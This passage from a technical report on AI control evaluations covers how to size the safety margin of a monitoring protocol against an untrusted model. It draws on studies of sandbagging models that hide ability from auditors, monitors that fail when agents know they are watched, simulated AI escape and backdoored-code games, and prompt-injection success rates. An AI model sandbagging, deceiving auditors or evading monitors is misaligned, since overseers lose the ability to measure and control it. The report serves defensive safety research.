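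METR's standard method suits measuring how well a model does legitimate software work. Someone assessing a hostile model has reason to count at least some of the cheating as success, because an attacker would use any flaw it found. But a bug in a test environment may have no counterpart in the developer's own systems, so the 270-hour estimate could be far too high. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

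The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks as stronger. A red-team model that never cheats and has a time horizon of 20 hours would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method, but far below it if cheating counted as success. Testers can partly avoid this problem by comparing the models on attack tasks that resemble the control evaluation, using one scoring rule chosen beforehand.

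### What a gap in capability does to the margin

Engels and three colleagues at MIT have measured how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side attacks and the other defends. They rated each model separately in each role with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If the attacker's score is E_A and the defender's is E_D, then

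P(defender wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_D)/400))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger side odds of ten to one.

| Game | The defender's task | Effect of more general capability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, defenders faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | Only the judge improves | 51.7% |
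| Backdoor Code | An auditor detects a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps a simulated AI from escaping | Only the monitor improves | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues measured the 400-point gap in general capability using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. They calculated the success rates from curves fitted to the game results, assuming the best possible number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Even with these steps, oversight failed about nine times in ten in two of the games. The success rate for Debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

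The Elo formula can also convert a weak red team into a lost margin. Each 400 points by which the untrusted model exceeds the red team multiplies the odds of a successful attack by ten:

| Success rate measured with the red team | Model 100 points stronger | 200 points stronger | 400 points stronger | 800 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 16% | 26% | 53% | 92% |

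If the red team was 400 points too weak, a protocol that let through 1% of attacks in the test could therefore let through 9% in use. This error is large compared with the statistical uncertainty in most tests. For example, if ten of 1,000 independent attacks succeeded, the sampling error would be a fraction of a percentage point.

The points in this table measure attacking skill, and a gap in general capability may translate into a larger or smaller gap in that skill. Engels and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve that is flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. If the rising part had a slope of 0.5, a 400-point gap in general capability there would become a 200-point gap in attacking skill.

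Attackers' performance rose steeply with their capability in Backdoor Code but barely changed in Debate and Wargames, so a weak red team would have distorted the Backdoor Code result far more than the other two. The more capable attackers succeeded more often in Backdoor Code because they produced more working faults. These faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models, so a developer who looked only at the monitor's detection rate for working attacks would have missed the increase in demand.

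These games are too simple for their slopes to apply to a real protocol. For instance, the hidden faults only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to people. The models were also hostile only because they were instructed to be. But a developer could measure the same curve for its own protocol by having several generations of models attack it under the same conditions.

### Whether the red team really tried

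A capable attacker that holds back produces the same result as a weak one. Holding back is sometimes easy to see, as when Engels and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of the Wargames experiment because it refused to play. Sandbagging is harder to recognise because the model seems to try and fail.

A model can also underperform unintentionally because its testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Researchers call this incomplete *elicitation*. It lowers the demand just as sandbagging does, so testers who want a strong attack should try to correct both, even if they can't tell them apart.

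*Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is difficult to establish because testers have to measure it relative to a capability that may itself be unknown. In one of its experiments, researchers tell a model that it should underperform on a dangerous-capability test because a high score would lead to changes that stop it from helping users. A model on a red team could have a similar motive if it expected every successful attack to lead to tighter safeguards.

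Clinical psychologists can test for feigned ignorance without knowing the patient's true ability. A person who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing would get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,300 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform, and found that the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

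The method would have limited use in a control evaluation even if it worked on every model. A sandbagging model could aim for a score at or slightly above chance, and an open-ended attack on a company's systems has no chance rate to compare against.

### An experiment on detecting sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether skilled investigators could identify sandbagging models, which hide some of their ability (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag. To confirm that the hidden ability was present, each of the two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the team unlocked the model. A second team of three or four people then investigated all five models without knowing which ones were sandbagging.

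| Stage | Time allowed | Methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 160 person-hours | Reading answers, varying prompts, examining internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase | 80 person-hours | The same models, with permission to train them | 2 of 5 |

Random guessing would average 2.5 out of 5. In the first phase, the investigators suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were confident in deploying only one model, which was in fact a sandbagger. The sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well enough that their mistakes looked genuine. In an easier trial game, in which the first team made only a token effort, the investigators had caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

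The investigators wrongly suspected one honest model because it performed worse than they expected for its apparent size. It was a small model disguised as a larger one. The prompts were also unreliable. The investigators tried some that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses, and seemingly unrelated prompts raised the scores of honest models at least as much as those of sandbaggers.

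Training worked much better as a remedy. Training on a single correct solution to a task from the evaluation fully restored the hidden performance of the one sandbagger the investigators tried it on. They ran out of time to try it on the other, but later analysis showed that it would have gained 35 percentage points. Some honest models also improved, one by 10 points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The size of the improvement also didn't show how much a model had been hiding, since the sandbagger that would have gained 35 points had been holding back only 13.

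This result is more encouraging for a red team than the score of 2 out of 5 suggests. An investigator trying to identify sandbaggers has to avoid accusing honest models, but a red team wants the strongest possible attack, so it doesn't matter if the training also improves an honest model. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers use such training for now to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for reliable ways to detect it.

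Finding a correct solution to train on can be difficult. In a control evaluation, that would be a successful attack, and the testers may not have one for the protocol they are testing. They could instead use an attack on a deliberately weakened version of the protocol. But when the investigators trained models on one task and tested them on another, the training helped only with the sandbagger that underperformed on many tasks, not the one that held back on a single kind of task. A model that hid only its best attacks might therefore keep hiding them.

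Taylor and colleagues caution that models with their own reasons for holding back may resist the training more than models that researchers have taught to underperform. They also could not estimate how often either side would win in general, because they had only ten models across both games and one team of investigators.

### Other signs of a half-hearted attack

Testers who can't rely on a model's answers might look at its reasoning or its internal activity. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could sandbag undetected in 16% to 36% of cases when a monitor read their reasoning. Reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is therefore some evidence that a model tried, but not enough on its own.

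Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, were the most successful method in the first phase of the auditing game. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on it. They also gave false alarms on harmless habits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that probes perform differently from model to model and struggle to generalise across types of deception.

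Sandbagging detectors also need testing. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) criticises the usual method, in which researchers build one sandbagging model and report how well the detector separates it from an honest one. It proposes repeating this build-and-test cycle against an opponent that adapts to the detector. A detection rate measured on one fixed model, like a protocol's success rate against one fixed attack, may not hold against an adaptive opponent.

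Another possible warning sign is that the model recognises the test. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track this and halt further progress if it exceeds set thresholds. But recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often engage in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI concludes that test awareness can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, so an assessor can't correct for it by always adjusting in the same direction.

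### Planting weaknesses for the red team to find

In a positive control, the testers plant a weakness in a copy of the protocol and the red team has to find it, which tests the team's skill and effort together. The team's success rate estimates q₁, the chance that a campaign would beat a bad protocol.

The estimate is rough if there are only a few planted weaknesses. If the red team finds nine of ten, the best estimate is 90%, but the lower 95% confidence bound is 61%. In the earlier example with q₁ at 90%, one failed campaign cut the chance that the protocol was bad from 50% to 10%. If q₁ is 61%, the chance falls only to 30%. Finding all ten would raise the lower bound to 74%.

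How hard the planted weaknesses are to find matters even more than their number. Testers tend to plant weaknesses they already understand, and these may be easier to find than the ones they have overlooked. It would help to plant weaknesses of varying difficulty. If a red team finds all ten easy ones, six of ten moderate ones and none of the hard ones, its failure to break the real protocol is good evidence that no easy weakness remains, but almost no evidence about hard ones.

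The red team shouldn't know which version of the protocol has a planted fault. A model that underperforms on every version will fail the positive control, which reveals the underperformance. To pass the control while hiding real weaknesses, a model has to find and report the planted faults and distinguish them from the real ones. Distinguishing them is harder when the planted faults resemble ordinary engineering mistakes.

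In the auditing game, the investigators used a positive control to test their deception probes. They told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose as performance fell. For one sandbagging model the score didn't rise, so they discarded that probe. The check didn't help them catch the model, but later analysis confirmed that the probe had been useless. Without the check, they might have taken a low score as evidence that the model was honest.

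### What the red team knew

An untrusted model working inside a company may read its monitor's code, see which actions the protocol blocks, or find notes left by earlier models. If the red team lacks this information, it wastes effort finding out what the real opponent would already know, so the measured demand is too low.

Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that monitors become substantially less reliable when an agent knows it is being monitored. Giving the monitor more information about the agent helped less than they expected. Knowledge of the protocol therefore seems to help the attack more than equivalent knowledge helps the defence, at least in their test environments.

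If a red team lacks information that the untrusted model might have, the developer can give it the relevant documents and code. The developer can also measure how much the information helps by briefing only half of the teams. If briefed teams succeed in 12% of campaigns and the others in 3%, the developer should use the 12% figure unless it can show that the untrusted model won't learn the same facts. Keeping the protocol secret from the red team, perhaps to prevent leaks, means that the evaluation measures the effect of secrecy as well as that of the defence.

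### How long the red team searched

The investigators in the auditing game ran out of time before they could try the method that would have exposed the second sandbagger. A red team can likewise stop just before it would have succeeded. Testers can look for this by plotting the share of successful campaigns against effort, measured in hours, attempts or computing cost.

We can learn little from a single point on this curve, because very different situations could produce it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), citing the International AI Safety Report, reports that attackers with ten attempts succeed about half the time at prompt injection, which means slipping harmful instructions into material that a model reads. That could be because every attempt has an independent 6.7% chance of success, or because half the targets have a weakness that attackers nearly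 always find within ten attempts and the rest have none.

| Attempts | Every attempt has a 6.7% chance | Half the targets have a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% |

If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, it is a lower bound on what a more patient opponent could achieve. If it has levelled off, more effort of the same kind probably won't change the result much. Where no attack succeeds, testers can plot partial progress instead, such as the number of layers the best attack so far has passed. If that number is still rising, the red team has not finished, even though its success rate is zero.

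A curve can also level off because the red team has run out of ideas. A second team that starts afresh is the best check. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by how many animals turn up in two separate catches, and testers can do the same with weaknesses. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses and another finds six. If four are the same, the estimated total is 12, and the teams have found ten different weaknesses between them, so about two remain. If only one is the same, the estimated total is 48 and about 35 remain. The true totals are probably higher, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others and both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

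The formula requires the teams to work independently. Two teams that use the same AI model to generate attacks will share many of its blind spots, even if they work for different companies and never communicate. Independence from the developer has a separate benefit, as it reduces the incentive to stop early or choose mild attacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors and includes provisions on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

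Such arrangements vary in degree. METR's contract for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this requirement, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

### Whether the attacks and the monitors matched real use

A strong and patient red team can still overlook a whole category of attack. If the red team in the earlier example never tried the tenth kind of action, which the protocol misses 40% of the time, it would report a worst case of 1%, and its results would not show the omission.

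Testers can find such gaps by listing everything the untrusted model can do in deployment and marking which actions the red team used in an attack. Records of ordinary work help with the list, but they may not represent other settings. OpenAI acknowledges this limit for its internal usage, which reflects its own researchers' workflows. It also runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour its fixed tests don't cover. When the agents expose a gap, staff check the finding and write a new fixed test for it. A control evaluation could similarly require each round of red teaming to cover at least the attacks from the previous round.

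The last premise is that the defence's monitors work in the test as they would on an ordinary day. Otherwise, the measured capacity will be wrong. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) illustrates how much a monitor's instructions can matter. It gave language models a monitoring task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. Seven models averaged 58.9% accuracy, not far above chance, but reached 83.8% once their instructions told them what to compare.

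A tester who knows which attacks are coming could easily give the monitor those better instructions. The protocol would then look much stronger in the test than it would be against an unanticipated attack. Replacing the monitor with a more capable model may not solve this. *The Oversight Gap* found no relation between a model's capability and its shortfall, although with nine models it could have detected only a large effect.

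Staff may also have less time to review alerts in normal use than in the test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that an organisation may be able to oversee its systems but fail to do so because of cost or negligence. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of actions and catches 95% of attacks in the test. At 100,000 actions a day, staff would receive 5,000 alerts. If they can review only 500, the developer has to raise the threshold so that the monitor flags 0.5% of actions. The monitor might then catch only 70% of attacks, and the developer should report that figure.

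In the worst case, the monitors aren't running, and any margin measured with them on is irrelevant. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in the internal evaluations where the July 2026 incident began.

OpenAI now checks its monitors during ordinary work by sending the second stage of review a random 5% of the activity that its first-stage probes don't flag. If the second stage finds 3 problems in that sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in all, plus any that both stages missed. A developer can compare the result with the miss rate from the control evaluation, though ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch than a planned attack.

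Leaving people out of the test can cause the opposite error. When Kale and colleagues passed only flagged cases to human reviewers, the share of misbehaviour caught rose by about 15%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A test of the software alone would have understated that protocol's capacity.

### Can a weaker team stand in for a stronger model?

These remedies don't help much when no available tester is as capable as the untrusted model. The only tester as capable as the developer's newest model may be that model itself, and it might sandbag when used on the red team. A model still in development may have no equal at all. On this view, no red team can stand in for a model stronger than any tester, so the margin is meaningless for the models that matter most.

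The usual argument for a red team's strength is that testers have more time, more information and more retries than the model would have. OpenAI's auditing agents, for example, get considerable computing power, can modify the task and the environment, and adapt each attempt to what they learned from the last. A deployed model lacks this control over its surroundings and may not get another attempt after its first mistake.

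Retries can compensate for a surprisingly large gap. If the red team succeeds in 1% of attempts and the model is 400 Elo points stronger at the attack, the model will succeed in about 9%. A red team with ten independent attempts also has a chance of just over 9% of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

So if the model would get one attempt, ten attempts by the red team would make up for the difference in skill. But this works only because the red team has some chance of success on each attempt. If the model could find a kind of attack that the red team can't think of, the red team has no chance of finding it, even in 10,000 attempts.

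Giving the red team more information addresses that problem better than giving it more retries. The engineers who built the protocol can tell the red team about shortcuts they took and parts they don't fully understand, which a stronger model would have to discover for itself. Extra time may also let a weaker team work out what a stronger model would notice at once. Neither information nor time can help with a weakness that no one involved can recognise.

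The testers may not really have these advantages, either. Ten people working for three months have about 5,000 hours, while 1,000 copies of the model running around the clock accumulate 720,000 hours in a month. The copies spend most of that time on assigned work, but they could gather information about the protocol while doing it, especially if they can share notes. A model that helps maintain the monitoring code may have more information about it than the red team does.

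A developer can use models it already has to measure how much a red team's advantages make up for lower skill. Suppose last year's model, with ten attempts and access to the monitor's code, beats a protocol in 12% of campaigns. This year's model, with one attempt and no access to the code, beats the same protocol in 11%. On that protocol, the extra attempts and code access made up for about one year's improvement in the model. Repeating the comparison for several pairs of models would show whether the result is consistent enough to apply to the next model.

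If every existing model is on the lower flat part of the curve described by Engels and colleagues, too weak to attempt a certain attack, all of them will fail however many advantages they have. Capability will then appear to make no difference in the comparison, although the next model may be the first to reach the rising part. A zero success rate across several generations is therefore weaker evidence that capability matters little than a low rate that changes slowly. Testers can check whether the models are all too weak or capability really makes little difference by making the protocol easier to beat until some of the models succeed.

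The reply seems convincing when the gap is modest and the weaker team already succeeds occasionally, because the testers can then measure how much the advantages help. For a much stronger model, or one that may attack in new ways, the reply is an assumption that the testers can't check with this test. The developer can still give that model less access, which reduces the number of attacks the red team has to anticipate.

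## Stating the margin with its uncertainty

Engineers sometimes have to vouch for a system that they can't test to failure or expose to the load they fear most. A developer whose newest model is stronger than any available red team has much the same problem. The laboratories that look after US nuclear weapons handle the problem by dividing the margin by its uncertainty. Earthquake engineers plot the chance of failure against the strength of the shaking and take a cautious estimate of capacity from the curve.

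### Margin divided by uncertainty

The United States carried out its last underground nuclear test in September 1992. Since then its national laboratories have assessed the nuclear stockpile using partial tests, old data and simulations, under a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Concerns about the framework led Congress to ask the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to evaluate it.

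The basic calculation requires no knowledge of weapons. Let C be the best estimate of capacity and D the best estimate of demand, so that the margin M is C − D, as before. The uncertainty U adds two allowances, one for how far the true capacity may fall below C and one for how far the true demand may exceed D:

M/U = (C − D) / (U_C + U_D)

If the ratio is above 1, the lowest credible capacity is higher than the highest credible demand. Suppose a protocol has an estimated capacity of 10, which could be as low as 8, and faces an estimated demand of 6, which could be as high as 7. M/U is then 4/3, or 1.33. If the testers learn that their red team may have been weaker than they thought, so that demand could be as high as 9, M/U falls to 4/5, or 0.8. The safety factor is 1.67 in both cases.

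*Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the council committee's 2008 report, calls the framework "sound and valuable" and recommends that the laboratories use it more. The laboratories had always measured margins, but QMU made them focus more on quantifying the uncertainties. It also helped them to decide which research to fund and to explain their conclusions to people outside the field.

The committee had more doubts about the ratio as a measure of confidence. The term "highest credible demand" implies that demand has a limit. If the distribution has a long tail, some possible demand always lies beyond the allowance, and even where a limit exists, analysts may be unable to show that their allowance reaches it. The laboratories recognised that the allowances are themselves estimates, and wanted a ratio well above 1 before they felt confident.

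They also hadn't agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two, so a reader who sees only "M/U = 2" can't tell how safe a protocol is. For the first protocol in this report, with a mean capacity of 10, a mean demand of 6 and standard deviations of 1, M/U is 2 if each allowance is one standard deviation and 1 if each is two. The reliability index for the same protocol is 2.83.

The laboratories estimated U mostly by varying the inputs to their simulations and recording how much the results changed. The committee points out that this assumes an imperfect simulation calculates its own sensitivities well. A control evaluation can go wrong in the same way. If testers vary the monitor's threshold and the number of attempts but use the same red team throughout, the range of results will look like a measure of uncertainty but leave out the largest source, which is the red team.

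### A known failure rate or an unknown one

One of the committee's examples shows why a single probability can mislead. Adapted to AI control, it compares two protocols. Testers know that the first stops 90% of attacks. The second stops either all attacks or none, and testers are 90% confident that it stops all of them.

| Chance of at least one success for the attacker | Protocol that stops 90% of attacks | Protocol that stops all attacks or none |
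|---|---|---|
| One attack | 10% | 10% |
| Ten independent attacks | 65% | 10% |
| One attack on two such protocols in series | 1% | 10% |

The two protocols look equally good against one attack, but adding a second layer helps only the first protocol, because two copies of the second protocol would share any weakness. The developer should test the second protocol more, since one competent attack would reveal which kind of protocol the developer has.

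The committee therefore recommends that the laboratories consider reporting a *probability of frequency*, which gives their confidence in each possible failure rate. At Sandia, one of the three laboratories, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) had similarly argued in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* that an M/U ratio does not show how the analysts arrived at U or whether they kept variability separate from lack of knowledge.

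In *An Overview of QMU at Sandia*, Miller (2015) separates variation among units from uncertainty in the estimate. The analyst chooses two percentages and asks, for example, whether the laboratory is 95% confident that at least 99.5% of units will exceed the requirement. The margin, M, is the distance from the requirement to the level that an estimated 99.5% of units exceed. The uncertainty, U, is the distance from that level down to its 95% confidence bound. In one of Miller's examples, the requirement is 9, the estimated level is 9.35 and the bound is 8.97. M/U is 0.35/0.38, or 0.92, which is below 1, so the laboratory can't make the claim even though its best estimate meets the requirement.

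This method can also save a lot of testing. In another of Miller's examples, engineers want to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of units stay below a limit. For an 80% chance of showing this, they need 13 tests if the margin is 1.5 and 110 if it is 0.375. If they only counted passes and failures, they would need 299 tests without a failure. The saving comes from measuring how close each unit came to the limit. Testers of a protocol could likewise record how much effort each campaign needed to succeed, instead of only whether it did. However, the calculation relies on the shape of the distribution in a region where there may be no data.

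### Fragility curves

In the 1980s, US regulators had to judge nuclear plants whose designers had often assumed weaker earthquakes than later studies suggested were possible. They needed to know how much more shaking the plants could take. A *fragility curve* plots one component's probability of failure against the strength of the shaking.

Kennedy, Murray and colleagues (1989), in *Assessment of Seismic Margin Calculation Methods*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe a curve with three parameters:

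- The *median capacity*, C_m, is the strength of shaking at which the component has an even chance of failing, on the best estimate.
- *Randomness*, β_R, is the scatter in capacity that would remain even if engineers knew the median exactly.
- *Uncertainty*, β_U, is how unsure the engineers are about the median.

Both βs are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, so a β of 0.3 means that values typically differ from the median by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction. Engineers also use β for the reliability index, which is a different quantity.

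Since nobody knows the median exactly, there is a whole family of curves, one for each level of confidence. Decision-makers found these hard to use, so engineers reduced them to a single number, the strength of shaking at which they have about 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most about 5%:

confident capacity = C_m × exp(−1.65 × (β_R + β_U))

On a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.65 standard deviations below the mean. Moving down by 1.65 β_R brings the probability of failure to 5%, and moving down by a further 1.65 β_U raises confidence in that figure from 50% to 95%.

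A seismic margin review compares the confident capacity with a "review earthquake" that the regulator and the plant's owner choose, without estimating how likely that earthquake is. Kennedy and colleagues explain that estimates of earthquake risk are so uncertain that they make decisions difficult. A control evaluation avoids a similar difficulty by assuming that the model attacks.

### A margin of 1.26

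Suppose testers measure a protocol's capacity in weeks of work by a standard red team. The median capacity is 8, so half of all campaigns would beat the protocol within eight weeks. With a β_R of 0.3 and a β_U of 0.4, the confident capacity is

8 × exp(−1.65 × 0.7) = 8 × 0.315 = 2.52

The specification assumes an opponent whose attack is worth two weeks of red-team work. The margin, the ratio of capacity to demand, is 2.52/2, or 1.26. If the real opponent is twice as strong, the demand is 4 weeks and the margin is 0.63, so the claim of 95% confidence in at most 5% failure is wrong.

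With a margin of 1.26, the testers' claim therefore fails if they underestimated the opponent by more than that factor. An error of 26% is small for AI evaluation, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

The full curves show what happens to the protocol itself as the opponent gets stronger.

| Opponent's strength, in red-team weeks | Failure probability, best estimate | Upper bound with 95% confidence | Average over the uncertainty |
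|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 0.001% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2.52 | 0.006% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 45% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

If the opponent's strength is 4, the developer can no longer make its claim, but the protocol would probably still stop the attack. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar gap for plant components. The median capacity was at least twice the confident capacity, so they concluded that failure is not imminent as soon as the shaking exceeds the confident capacity.

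That reassurance may not apply to AI control. A wall weakens gradually as the shaking increases, but an attacker who finds one reliable method may go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. Testers should check that their results look like a smooth curve before using the formula.

The developer can also use the formula to decide where to spend its effort. If more testing halved β_U to 0.2 and left the median unchanged, the confident capacity would rise to 3.5 and the margin to 1.75. Perfect knowledge of the median would raise the margin to 2.44. To raise it further, the developer would have to strengthen the protocol or make it more consistent, for instance by staffing nights as well as days.

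### The data behind the curve

Testers need some successful campaigns to draw a fragility curve for a protocol, because they can't locate the median from failed ones alone. To get successes, they may have to let the red team work far longer than the specified opponent could, or give it extra help, while the developer leaves the protocol unchanged.

Suppose eight independent red teams of similar skill beat the protocol after 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 11 and 13 weeks. Averaging the logarithms of these times gives an estimated median of about 8 weeks. The standard deviation of the logarithms, about 0.31, is an estimate of β_R. If one team had given up after 13 weeks, the testers would know only that it needed more than 13 weeks. Leaving that team out would make the protocol look weaker than it is. Standard methods for survival data can handle these incomplete results, provided the testers record when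 each team stopped.

With eight campaigns, the sampling error in the median is 0.31/√8, or 0.11. This covers only the chance variation in which eight teams took part. It leaves out the possibility that the graders missed a success, or that staff responded faster than they would on an ordinary night. Using 0.11 as β_U would ignore these other sources of uncertainty and give a confident capacity of about 4 and a margin of 2. If β_U is really 0.4, these other sources account for nearly all of it. To estimate them, testers would need to repeat the tests with different graders, shifts and types of task, and some of the figure would still rest on judgement.

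If the margin is meant to cover uncertainty about whether the red team was as strong as the real opponent, β_U should not include that uncertainty. Otherwise the assessor allows for the same error twice.

### Four analysts and one wall

Kennedy and colleagues tested how much judgement affects the result. Four consultants worked separately from the same drawings to calculate capacities for the same five components, one of them at two heights in the building. They largely agreed on how each component would fail.

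For a typical component, the consultants' highest confident capacity was 1.48 times their lowest. After they compared and revised their work, the typical ratio fell only to 1.39. Discussion didn't bring them closer where they had disagreed most, and for a reinforced block wall the ratio rose from 1.63 to 1.97.

This spread is larger than the 1.26 margin. If four assessors of an AI protocol differed as much, one could report a comfortable margin and another none from the same test results. They would probably differ more, because Kennedy and colleagues expected greater disagreement if analysts also had to decide for themselves what counts as failure.

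In this study, engineers agreed no more closely on the confident capacity than on the median, although an expert panel had expected them to. But all four consultants accepted every confident capacity as conservative, and disagreed only about how conservative each was. They drew on evidence from past earthquakes and tests of real equipment. Assessors of AI protocols have no comparable record, so agreement among them would be less reassuring.

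Two of the consultants calculated each capacity twice, once by estimating the curve and once by following fixed rules that prescribe conservative values for inputs such as material strength. Their results were somewhat closer under the rules, typically differing by a factor of 1.11 rather than 1.30. AI control evaluators could agree on similar rules, such as always briefing the red team fully and using the slowest shift's response times. This would make their results easier to compare, but nobody has yet worked out how conservative such rules would be.

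Kennedy and colleagues recommend peer review for every margin study. They also suggest that before anyone tests a component, independent engineers publish their predictions of how and when it will fail. Before a red-team campaign, assessors could likewise write down which layer they expect to fail first and after how many weeks. Poor predictions would be a reason to use a larger β_U next time.

### From red-team effort to risk

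A margin can inform a decision when it supports a larger argument about harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* presents such an argument for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and an *uplift model* converts this time into expected damage per year.

The model needs to know how long would-be attackers persist before giving up, and how their chance of success grows with the time they invest. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of time invested and p(t) the chance of success after time t, the risk is

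R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant. The difference is the *uplift*, the harm that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the first case uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which looks like a slip, since the definitions include a separate curve.)

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a user needs t weeks with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another E weeks, then

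p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t)

Suppose that there are 100 attempts a year, of which 90 last four weeks and 10 last 12 weeks, and that each success causes $10 million of damage. The red team's results imply that the safeguards triple the time needed, so an attempt gets as far in 12 weeks with the protected assistant as in four with an unprotected one. The developer will accept an uplift of at most $5 million a year.

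| Situation | Chance of success in 4 weeks | Chance of success in 12 weeks | Expected successes per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 10% | 2.80 | $26.1 million |
| Safeguards triple the time | 0.2% | 2% | 0.38 | $1.9 million |
| Safeguards only double the time | 0.5% | 4% | 0.85 | $6.6 million |

In the third row, the uplift is below the limit by a factor of 2.6. If real attackers get past the safeguards twice as fast as the red team did, as in the last row, the uplift more than triples and exceeds the limit. A margin of 2.6 in money is therefore a margin of less than 2 in the attacker's skill. The developer should report the second figure too, because the red team's strength is the hardest thing to confirm from the test.

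The developer in the example keeps testing after release and commits to correcting the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the limit. To check that a month is soon enough, the example simulates the sudden spread of a universal jailbreak. With its illustrative figures, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still need time to use what they obtain. The delay would be much shorter for an untrusted model that needs only minutes to do harm.

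The safety case presents these steps as nested claims, each with evidence. One claim is that the red team's members are on average more competent than novices, have comparable resources and have good reason to try hard. To support this, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, gives them at least as much information as a novice would have, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The claim is convincing because the opponent is an amateur with less than $30,000. In a control evaluation, the opponent may be more capable than anyone on the red team, so the same claim becomes the weakest part of the argument.

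Several other claims rest on expert assessment alone, including that the uplift model's assumptions and parameters are conservative. For instance, the model assumes that attempts are independent and that attackers make the same requests whether or not the assistant has safeguards. According to the example, some of the model's assumptions are false, but a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution.

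For a control evaluation, the top claim could be that harm from the untrusted model stays below a limit even if the model attacks. The 1.26 margin would support one part of that claim, namely that the protocol stops at least 95% of attacks by the specified opponent. Separate claims would have to establish that the specification fits the model and that the developer will run the protocol as tested.

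### How confident to be in the argument

The 95% in a confident capacity covers only the doubts that the assessor put into β_U, not doubts about the premises concerning the red team and the monitors. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of six premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or 74%. It could be as high as 95% if the doubts all have the same cause, or as low as 70% if no two premises could be false together. A developer that reports "95% confidence" without mentioning the premises overstates its confidence.

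Specialists in other industries have studied how much confidence a safety case deserves, and some think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the practice. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize most safety cases for advanced AI for starting only after the developer has built the model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already meant to do.

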